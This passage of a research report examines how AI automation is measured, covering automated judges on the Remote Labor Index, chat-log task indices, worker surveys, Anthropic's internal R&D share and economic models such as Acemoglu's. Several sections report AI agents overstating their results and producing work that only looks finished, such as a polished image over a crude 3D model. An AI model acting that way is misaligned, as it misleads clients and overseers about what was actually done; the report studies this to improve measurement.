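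Checking whether an output is right takes the least human effort when a program can do it. The AI can then try again after each failure with no human involved. An AI that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of succeeding at least once in three, as long as the attempts are independent and the program catches every error. It is then fair to count the task as automated, even though a single attempt is not very reliable.

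These also tend to be the tasks AI does best. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents perform best on "easy-and-cheap-to-verify software engineering tasks" that need little originality. So a list made up mostly of such tasks will give a high count, both because the models are better at them and because a lower pass mark is easier to defend. The same count on a list of tasks that only an expert can check would be more impressive.

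### Automated judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, which makes AI judges appealing. The Center for AI Safety tried one on the Remote Labor Index, using an agent built on a leading model. The agent opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The Center calibrated the judge on four older systems: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of their deliverables, and the researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge passed about the same share. They then used it on two newer models that had played no part in the calibration:

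| | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge ranked the six systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. It also placed the two new models well above the rest. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute capability.

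A plot of the judge's results over time would show the right direction of progress but a much steeper rise than the human evaluators' results, even in relative terms. The human evaluators passed about 2.5 times as many projects from Opus 4.8 as from the older systems, while the judge passed about six times as many.

A judge can have this effect even if it is usually right. Suppose it correctly passed all of GPT-5.5's acceptable deliverables. It would then have had to pass about 12% of the unacceptable ones to produce an automation rate of 17.9%. It would have been right on 88% of projects, yet the rate would still have almost tripled, because there were 15 unacceptable deliverables for every acceptable one. The same judge would distort a better model's result much less. If people would accept 60% of a model's work, a judge that wrongly passed 12% of the rest would report 65%.

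Calibration didn't prevent the error because a threshold that suits one set of mistakes may not suit another. The older systems' failures may have been easier to see. As models improve, more of their unacceptable work looks nearly right, and a judge that could recognise an empty file may miss a subtler fault. The Center's own explanation is that judging is difficult too. The judge has to operate professional software, which is one of the things current agents do worst, so it shares many weaknesses with the agents it marks.

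OpenAI had a similar experience with GDPval, though it measured agreement instead of pass rates. The Center for AI Safety reports that GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The experts agreed 71% of the time, so the grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. The agreement rate could be the same whether the grader's errors mostly favoured the AI, which would inflate its score, or were random, which would pull the score towards 50%. The Remote Labor Index experiment is more informative for counting automated tasks because it compared the pass rates directly.

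### Work that only looks finished

One project in the Remote Labor Index asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, with no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety points out that a judge can catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file. A judge that looked only at the picture might pass the project, although the client would have nothing to build from.

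People are used to judging work partly by its appearance. When a person makes a picture of a bathroom design from a 3D model, a good picture is evidence of a good model, so a client can often check the picture alone. This shortcut fails when an AI can make the picture without the model. It also fails for a report with confident conclusions and invented footnotes. An all-or-nothing count makes the error worse, because a fake that gets past the judge receives as much credit as real work.

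An agent's own account of its work isn't a good substitute for inspecting that work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in the article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". The Center for AI Safety also found that its worker agents were too optimistic about their output, so it paired them with a critic.

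Software tests are less easily swayed by how good work looks, but they check only what somebody thought to test. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked, but the projects couldn't easily use it as it was because it had too few tests, the wrong formatting or poor overall quality. METR suggests that benchmarks that score code automatically may overstate how well agents do in practice.

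Test designers can make cheating harder by also checking for things that shouldn't have happened. AutomationBench, a benchmark from the workflow company Zapier, uses software to inspect the final state of simulated business applications. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that the inspection includes such checks. An agent that has to email three people can't pass by emailing the whole company. Inspection by software works well when a task has a definite end state. The software can show that the right customers received an email, but not whether the email was any good, so somebody still has to read a sample.

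## Counting the tasks people already hand to AI

Raters and testers try to find out what an AI could do if given a task. The third source of evidence is the tasks people already give it. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, and a language model can sort these by the kind of work they involve. Nobody has to write test tasks or grade the results, but a record of what people asked for doesn't show whether the AI provided it.

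### From a chat to a task count

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, started the Anthropic Economic Index with a million Claude.ai conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Those conversations are private, so Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, built a similar index from WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million exchanges with ChatGPT. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT while researchers collected their chats.

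The steps below are the ones Somerstep and colleagues used, except that the minimum in the fourth step comes from Handa and colleagues:

1. Filter for work. After removing duplicates and chats in other languages than English, they had about 1.67 million left. A language model judged 789,768 of these (47%) to be related to work.
2. Summarise. The same model condensed each chat into a single request.
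3. Match to O*NET tasks. Another model turned each summary and each task statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search found the three tasks closest to each summary. A third model then discarded tasks that didn't involve the same core skill or activity. This left 668,380 chats with at least one task.
4. Set a minimum. A task counts as in use if it has at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
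5. Add up by occupation. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are in use.

Suppose a bookkeeper pastes a bank statement and a ledger into a chat and asks which entries don't match. The chat's summary might be "find discrepancies between a bank statement and a ledger", and the closest task would be reconciling accounts. That task counts as in use after 14 more such chats, provided they come from enough user accounts. If handling invoices also reaches the minimum but payroll and phone calls don't, bookkeepers score 50%.

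The minimum number of conversations replaces the pass mark, so fifteen chats in which the AI got the reconciliation wrong count as much as fifteen in which it got it right. Handa and colleagues' minimum comes from the privacy rules of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in bulk, and is unrelated to the quality of the AI's work.

A fixed minimum also makes the count depend on sample size. A task that comes up once in 100,000 conversations will appear about ten times in a million, which is too few to meet it. In two million, the task will appear about 20 times and count as in use, even though people use AI for it no more than before.

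### The Anthropic Economic Index

Handa and colleagues found some use of Claude in a wide range of occupations, but seldom for most of an occupation's tasks:

| Share of tasks in use | Occupations that reach it | Example | In use | Not in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25% | 36% | Physical therapists | Research, patient education | Hands-on treatment |
| At least 50% | 11% | Marketing managers | Market research, strategy | Coordinating trade shows |
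| At least 75% | 4% | Foreign language and literature teachers | Planning course content | Writing grant proposals |

Claude can't give hands-on treatment, but it was able to draft a grant proposal in early 2025. Perhaps few language teachers asked it to, or perhaps they did and their conversations were counted under another occupation. O*NET lists a shared task separately for each occupation, and Handa and colleagues matched each conversation to only one task. They report very similar results when they allowed several matches.

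They also couldn't tell who was asking, so a question about nutrition counts towards dietitians' tasks even if it comes from someone planning their own meals. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest share of conversations, at 37.2%.

They classified 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation. Their definition of automation is loose, because it includes exchanges in which the user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. The record also ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the user rewrote the email before sending it, or sent it at all.

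The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a plain task count. It found more than 3,000 different work tasks in Claude.ai conversations, about a sixth of O*NET's list. Use was very uneven, with the ten most common tasks making up 24% of conversations.

For the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of for one week, and found that use varies with the time of year and the day of the week. On April 14, just before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The March edition used conversations from February 5 to 12, so it could have missed a tax task that would easily have reached the minimum in April. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends.

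People also delegate more of the same task in some products than in others. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork products, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is built for longer independent work, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose the most capable models, but Anthropic found that they delegate more even when the model is the same. So a rise in automated use may mean that people have switched products rather than that AI has become more capable.

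### Why the open index found so much less

Somerstep and colleagues found that only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's data. If both shares apply to O*NET's 923 occupations, that is about four occupations instead of 37.

A fairly modest difference in use could produce a tenfold gap here. If people had used Claude for a quarter fewer tasks in every occupation in Anthropic's data, an occupation at 90% would drop to 67.5%. Only occupations that started at 100% would still reach 75%, so nearly all of the 4% could disappear.

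Differences between the two datasets could easily explain the gap. WildChat includes conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5, which could do less than the Claude models of early 2025, so people had less reason to use them for a wide range of work. The users also seem to have had different interests. Among the occupations with heavy use, the arts come first in WildChat, while computing comes first in Claude's data.

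The threshold is a less likely cause. Somerstep and colleagues adjusted it for their smaller number of conversations, which should remove much of the effect of sample size.

The effect of matching is harder to judge. They matched each chat to up to three tasks, which produced about 1.67 million matches, compared with the million that Handa and colleagues got by matching each conversation to one task. This should have raised the number of tasks in use, unless the extra matches went to tasks that already had plenty. They also used a different embedding model, and checked it by comparing how close entries are in the embeddings with how close they are in O*NET's hierarchy. The correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the model Anthropic had used. Both are low, and the check used no chats, so it can't show whether the chats were matched to the right tasks.

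The difference in data is probably the main cause, but nobody has tested this. Researchers could do so by running Anthropic's matching method on WildChat. The cause would be the data if the result stayed near 0.4%, and the matching method if it rose to about 4%.

### Testing an agent on the same kinds of task

Somerstep and colleagues also tested whether an AI could do the work. They chose nine occupations that appeared often in their index and paired O*NET tasks with software tools an agent can operate. A language model then combined three pairs at a time into workplace requests, each with an expected sequence of steps and an answer key for each use of a tool. In one scenario, a human resources specialist wants to test an employee's programming skills. The agent has to look up the employee, check their leave balance, write a question, build a quiz and schedule the exam.

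The almost 5,000 scenarios covered only 130 tasks. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote the scenarios, did the work and simulated the tools. It made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. Its average score for following the right sequence of steps was 4.08 out of 5, so it usually had the right plan but often got the details wrong. If its errors are independent, it would get all the calls right in a five-call request only 8% of the time.

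In a second version, the requests left out important details, and a simulated user answered the agent's questions. With this help the agent completed more of the steps, but it made more mistakes in its tool calls and more claims that the tools' output didn't support.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that capability is ahead of use. They measure capability as the share of scenarios in which the agent scored 5 out of 5 for the sequence of steps, and this was higher than the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in their index. But an agent can get full marks for the sequence and still schedule an exam for the wrong day, so a stricter pass mark would narrow the gap. The comparison also sets an agent from 2026 against chats with much older models such as GPT-3.5, which people could not have used from a chat window to operate several connected programs.

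A survey in Anthropic's June edition gives some independent support for the same conclusion. About 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude, and lower than the share that a language model could do in theory. Anthropic points out that the survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot, and that not everybody does every task in their occupation. The answers are also opinions, though they come from people who know the job and have tried the AI.

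### Asking workers about their own tasks

Chat logs cover only people who use AI, so they can't show how many workers do a task without it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* with a nationally representative survey of US workers, run in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They identified each worker's occupation and took its ten most important activities from O*NET. Workers then ticked the activities they regularly did and the ones they had used generative AI to help with. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

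Workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most of these tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use AI. In a hypothetical occupation, 30% of the workers who do each task use AI for it. The occupation scores 100% if a task counts when some workers use AI for it, but 0% if a task counts only when most do.

Most workers who don't use AI for a task could use the same models as those who do. So the difference probably depends more on the workers and their employers than on what AI can do.

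Bick and colleagues also checked how well exposure ratings predict adoption. The ratings explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks, depending on which rating is used. Clerical and administrative work tends to have high exposure but low adoption. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills or face rules about compliance and data privacy. Work with low exposure but high adoption tends to give people a lot of autonomy, so they have fewer obstacles to using AI and benefit more from increasing their output.

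Their main criticism of chat logs is about how conversations are matched to tasks. An O*NET task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation, so a classifier often needs information about the user's job to choose the right one. Without it, the classifier tends to choose a generic task. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. Most people edit as part of another task, such as drafting a legal document.

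If a classifier files a lawyer's contract under editing, the count for lawyers is too low and the count for editors may be too high. This happens often enough that the ten most common tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, compared with 22% in the survey. The correlation between any two of the four datasets is below 0.4. The same problem may also affect Anthropic's survey, because 23% of its respondents are managers but only 4% of sessions match management tasks. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for other work.

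Bick and colleagues recommend using chat logs to measure basic activities, such as writing, instead of detailed O*NET tasks. Their survey seems clearly better for measuring task-level adoption, because it starts from the worker's occupation and includes people who don't use AI. But it covers at most ten tasks per worker and measures only augmentation, meaning whether AI helped. Somerstep and colleagues also cite evidence that people underreport their AI use in surveys.

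### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

A company that studies its own work can see much more than the chats. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. The company estimated that Claude led about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

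Epoch AI points out that O*NET's task statements are too broad for this purpose. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic made its own list. The company extracted about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level of automation.

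The levels are Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The top three are:

- Collaborates (3): AI does large parts of the task under close human direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
- Leads (4): AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- Autonomous (5): AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

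No work reached level 5, so by a strict standard Claude automated 0% of Anthropic's research and development, even though it led 26% of that work and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

More than 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, just below the level that counts as led. If much of the 26% was also at level 3 in February, a moderate improvement in Claude could explain the jump, as it could in any count where many tasks are close to the pass mark.

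It is hard for outsiders to judge whether the ratings are right. Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective", and Claude was rating its own contribution. Grading slightly too generously between levels 3 and 4 could raise the figure a lot, because so much of the work is close to that line. People at Anthropic could check this by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

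In an outside assessment in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was much of the reason, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The estimate makes a large contribution from Claude more plausible, but it can't confirm the 26% because it is an estimate of speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

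### What use says about capability

The number of tasks people give to AI can overstate how many it can do, because people also try tasks it can't handle. A chatbot gets new users all the time, and fifteen of them could each try the same impossible request once. Repeated use by the same people would be better evidence, since a bookkeeper who got a useless reconciliation in March has little reason to ask for another in April. Even then, the AI may be doing only the easy part of the task.

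Chatterji and co-authors looked for signs of success in ChatGPT conversations by analysing whether users seemed satisfied. Somerstep and colleagues object that a user's mood doesn't depend only on whether the answer was right. For example, a user may well thank the AI for an answer that contains an invented footnote they haven't yet noticed.

The number of tasks in use can also understate what AI can do. A task may be missing because the AI can't do it, but also because an employer forbids it, the classifier assigned it to another occupation, or nobody has thought of trying. For example, raters expect AI to help with much of clerical work, but few clerical workers use it. Chat logs and surveys can't show whether the raters are wrong or something else keeps the workers from using AI. To find out, someone would have to give an AI a sample of the clerical work and check the results.

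## From a number of tasks to economic value

In a task count, a five-minute form counts as much as a month-long audit. So an employer who knew exactly which tasks an AI could do still wouldn't know how much money the AI could save, or how much more the business could produce. Both also depend on what each task is worth, what the AI costs, and how much the tasks depend on one another.

### Weighting by hours, wages or output

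An imaginary law office does four tasks and, unlike most, bills its clients for each one separately. AI systems X and Y can each automate two of the four tasks, so both have a task share of 50%.

| Task | Hours a month | Wages | Fees | Systems that can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File documents | 60 | $1,200 | $1,000 | X |
| Draft letters | 20 | $600 | $1,500 | X and Y |
| Research case law | 12 | $1,200 | $2,500 | Y |
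| Negotiate settlements | 8 | $2,000 | $5,000 | Neither |
| **Share for X** | 80% | 36% | 25% | |
| **Share for Y** | 32% | 36% | 40% | |

X is far ahead when tasks are weighted by hours, Y is ahead when they are weighted by fees, and the two tie when they are weighted by wages. Hours suit an office that is short of staff time. Wages show what an employer could stop paying, and economists often use them because governments publish them by occupation. Fees come closest to economic value, but few businesses could assign a fee to each task. A law firm's client, for example, pays for a settlement and not for the filing, even though the lawyers couldn't reach a settlement without the files.

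Weighting tasks across a whole economy also requires an estimate of how workers divide their time. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes how the economists Freund and Mann grouped about 20,000 O*NET tasks into 38 clusters of tasks that need similar skills. Jobs differ in how much time each cluster takes. By their estimate, language models are most likely to automate "processing and analyzing records". This cluster is under 3% of a count of clusters, but it could fill most of a records clerk's week and almost none of a plumber's.

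Outsourced work does have prices, and weighting projects by price can change the result. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Baidu, gives the human working time and an estimated price for each of 100 office tasks. The model with the highest average score didn't capture the most value when the tasks were weighted by price.

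Prices depend on who does the work and where, as well as on how useful it is. The tasks in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark are jobs for a junior assistant, priced in Chinese yuan. They take 2.32 hours and cost $6.86 on average, or about $3 an hour. The projects in the Remote Labor Index average $600 for 28.9 hours, or about $21 an hour. Merging the two lists and weighting them by price would make an hour of freelance project work count about seven times as much as an hour of junior assistant work.

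Weights also change as automation spreads. Once a machine makes a task cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on the tasks that humans still do, which economists call the Baumol effect. If the weights are based on current prices, an AI could take over more and more work while its share of the total barely rises. Using weights from before the automation avoids this.

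### Davidson's value-weighted share

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fixed the weights at 2020. Tom Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to estimate how quickly AI could go from having a large economic impact to doing all cognitive work. The measure is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020:

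value-weighted share = 2020 value of the cognitive tasks AI can readily perform / 2020 value of all cognitive tasks

A task is cognitive if someone could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it. Cognitive tasks include parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber looking at a pipe and working out what is wrong with it.

"Readily" also requires that organisations could profitably do the engineering and change their workflows so that AI can do the task in practice, and that they could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Suppose an AI can enter a firm's invoices, but connecting it to the ledger would cost $200,000 and save $10,000 a year. The AI would pass a test of invoice entry but wouldn't readily perform the task at that firm. The same is true of an AI that a hospital could use only after spending three years rebuilding its records system.

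Davidson distinguishes tasks AI could readily perform from tasks it could readily automate. Automating a task in this sense also requires enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every person now doing the task. An AI that needed a whole data centre to do one accountant's work could perform accounting but not automate it.

The report's main forecast is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with a best guess of about three years. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so the 20% milestone is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson considers this a little high because many of the tasks include physical work. The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, but automating a single activity such as driving could be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed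 the economy.

Davidson acknowledges that the share will be hard to measure, that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, and that the definition does not specify how much the AI may cost. But the definition is more useful than the one in OpenAI's charter, which also refers to economically valuable work, because it includes a date for the weights and a rule for what counts. It still measures capability rather than adoption, since firms that could readily use AI may decide not to.

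### Whether automation pays

A task that an AI can do may still be cheaper to leave to a person. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an MIT-led study, was the first to include this cost comparison in an estimate for a whole class of tasks. It opens with the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled takes about 6% of their time, and a camera with a trained vision model could do it. The most the owner could save is 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, which is far less than the system would cost.

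The study applied the same reasoning to computer vision across the US economy:

1. The researchers searched O*NET and identified 420 tasks that a vision system might do.
2. They surveyed people who knew the jobs about how accurate the work has to be.
3. They estimated what a system with that accuracy would cost over five years, including engineering, data, training, maintenance and running costs.
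4. They compared this with what each firm pays people to do the task.

Only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks were for work that a firm would save money by automating. The Decoder's *Visual AI may change the job market slower than expected* reports that 36% of non-farm jobs include at least one exposed vision task, but only 8% include one worth automating. Vision tasks make up 1.6% of all pay, so the tasks worth automating make up about 0.4%.

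The main obstacle is the fixed cost, which a small firm has to recover from the time saved by very few workers. If the bakery's system cost $20,000 a year, it would pay for itself only in a bakery with at least seven bakers, since each baker spends $2,880 worth of time on the task. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even point the minimum viable scale. If 100 bakeries of the original size shared the system, each would pay $200 and save $14,400. Without sharing, automation would spread slowly. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that even if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take decades before vision tasks were worth automating for firms.

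Svanberg and colleagues considered only systems as good as the worker they would replace. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, from the same MIT group, let firms choose how much of a task to automate. Accuracy gets disproportionately expensive as it approaches 100%, so firms often do best to stop earlier. Suppose a factory pays inspectors $100,000 a year. The figures below are invented, but they have the same pattern:

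| Share of inspections the AI handles | AI cost | Remaining wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $20,000 | $20,000 | **$40,000** |
| 95% | $50,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The cheapest choice is to automate 80% of the inspections. A strict count of automated tasks would not include inspection, because people still do part of it, even though the factory has cut its costs by more than half.

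Li and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for individual firms, and that most of the saving comes from partial automation. The share worth automating rises sharply if one provider serves every firm that has the task. The 11% estimate is lower than the earlier 23%, but the two studies model costs differently, so the difference isn't evidence that vision systems have become a worse investment.

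### What language models cost

Language models have much lower fixed costs for the user, because the developer spreads the expense of training over all its customers. The cost of running them also seems low compared with wages. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, a LessWrong post that uses METR's data, compares the cost of an AI's successful attempts with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. For tasks near a model's time horizon, where it succeeds about half the time, the median successful attempt costs roughly 3% of what a person would. This ratio hasn't risen as models have taken on longer tasks. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

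The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that the hourly cost of the best models may be rising exponentially. According to the post, his method divides the budget a model needs for its most expensive tasks by the length of a much shorter task. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's method assigns it a budget of over $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. The post is more convincing about typical costs, although models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them.

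A cheap attempt isn't useful if it fails, so *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes comparing the expected cost of one correct solution with the cost of hiring an expert. If each independent attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, a correct solution costs C/p on average. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), the two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.5% of answers right for less than $0.25 a task, or about $0.30 per correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite got 78% right for $0.03 a task, or about $0.04 per correct answer. The two more accurate models cost up to $0.22 more per task and make 4.5 fewer errors per 100 tasks, so they are worth the extra money if an error costs more than about $5.

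These figures leave out the cost of finding the errors. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, an AI attempt costs $3 and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt costs $10. One success takes two attempts on average and costs 2 × ($3 + $10) = $26, of which $20 is for checking. The firm saves money if the AI eventually succeeds, but a further fall in the price of AI would save it little more. On some work, the AI isn't good enough at any price. All the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were cheaper and faster than people, but the best scored 17.91 points, compared with 27.79 for the human baseline.

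None of these studies estimates what share of exposed language tasks is worth automating, so they don't provide a language-model equivalent of the 23%. Li and colleagues expect the share of work worth automating to be considerably larger once language models are included, but give no figure. Small firms may still find it hard to recover the cost of connecting a model to their own records and retraining staff. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026) reports Thompson's view, from an interview, that the fixed costs of implementation favour larger firms.

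### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released as a working paper in 2024, MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) uses a share of tasks to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity across the whole economy. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the productivity gain equals the share of the economy that a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving there.

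The calculation has three inputs:

1. **Exposed share: 19.9%.** This is the share of the economy made up of tasks exposed to AI, based on Eloundou and colleagues' labels.
2. **Share worth automating: 23%.** Acemoglu takes this from the computer vision study. Multiplying it by the exposed share leaves 4.6% of the economy.
3. **Cost saving: about 14%.** Experiments with AI tools found average labour savings of a little under 30%. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so total costs fall by about half as much.

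With the saving at 14.4%, the productivity gain over ten years is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%, which is less than 0.07% a year. (Rounding the inputs to 20%, 23% and 14% gives 0.64%.) In a $30 trillion economy, annual output would be about $200 billion higher by the end of the decade.

The arithmetic is correct, but each input is open to dispute, and because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any one changes the result in proportion. The 23% seems the weakest, because it describes firms that have to build their own vision systems, while a firm can rent a language model from its first day. The third input also fits poorly with the first, since a task counts as directly exposed only if AI would save at least half the time it takes. If the labour saving were 50% and labour made up 57% of costs, the gain would be 1.3%, twice Acemoglu's figure.

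*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the cost saving to account for better models. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in AI models was associated with an 8% reduction in the time people took. It projects this trend forward and calculates 19.9% × 175.1% × 57%, or about 20%, which is thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. The calculation omits the 23% and uses a 175.1% rise in productivity in place of a cost saving. The two measures are almost equal when small, but a cost saving cannot exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175.1% more productive does 2.751 times as much per hour, so each task takes 36.4% of the original time and the saving is 63.6%. With that saving, the result is 0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 = 7.2%.

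The table repeats the sum with different combinations of inputs:

| What changes | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Newer vision estimate | 19.9% | 11% | 14.4% | 0.32% |
| Full credit for tasks that need extra software | 47% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 19.9% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
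| Same, with the larger saving from better models | 19.9% | 100% | 36.3% | 7.2% |
| All three at their highest | 47% | 100% | 36.3% | 17% |

The highest result is more than fifty times the lowest. The larger gains are especially rough estimates, because the 47% is a share of tasks rather than output and Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. But the table shows that the formula can also give a large effect, and that Acemoglu's result is small because his inputs are small.

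The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also keeps Acemoglu's framework and changes the inputs. It defines a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. A cutoff like this can have a large effect on the estimate, because a job counts as exposed at 51% but not at 49%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, another LessWrong post, questions both the estimates and the choice of which effects to include. The formula measures how much cheaper AI makes existing work, so it misses new tasks and products, as any list of today's jobs does. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* has the same limitation because it assumes that the economy's tasks stay fixed.

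The other common objection is that models keep improving. A ten-year forecast based on exposure labels and experiments from the time of early chatbots assumes, in effect, that AI hardly gets better. This objection is strong, and models have already improved a great deal. But it is a reason to update the inputs each year rather than give up the method.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem works for small changes, but people who count tasks often want to know what happens when AI can do half of all work, or nearly all of it. The tasks that people still do then set the limit. Suppose a product takes one hour of work and AI takes over a share s of that time at no cost. Each product now takes 1 − s hours, so output per worker rises to at most

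1 / (1 − s)

times what it was. In the imaginary office from the start of this report, Model B's four tasks took up 55% of the week, so the office could do at most 2.2 times as much work with the same staff. If people have to check the AI's work, the limit is lower. At s = 90%, checks that take a fifth of the original time would reduce the maximum from 10 times to 3.6 times.

| Working time automated | Maximum output per worker | Gain from automating one more percentage point |
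|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 11% |
| 98% | 50 times | 100% |

The last tasks to be automated are worth the most because they take up all the time that is left. Phoning late payers takes five of the office's 40 hours, so its weight by hours is 12.5%. If AI did everything else, staff could spend all 40 hours on the calls, and the office could produce at most eight times its original output. Automating the calls would then remove that limit. A fixed set of weights can't reflect this, because a task's value depends on which other tasks AI can already do.

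This happens when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far one input can replace another. When it is zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When it is above one, enough of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

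Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model applies a similar idea to quality. A product's value depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together, so one bad component can ruin it. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. With ten tasks at a quality of 0.9 each, the product is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of its full value. Perfecting one task raises that by only 0.04, but if the other nine are already perfect, perfecting the last one raises the value by 0.10, from 0.90 to 1.

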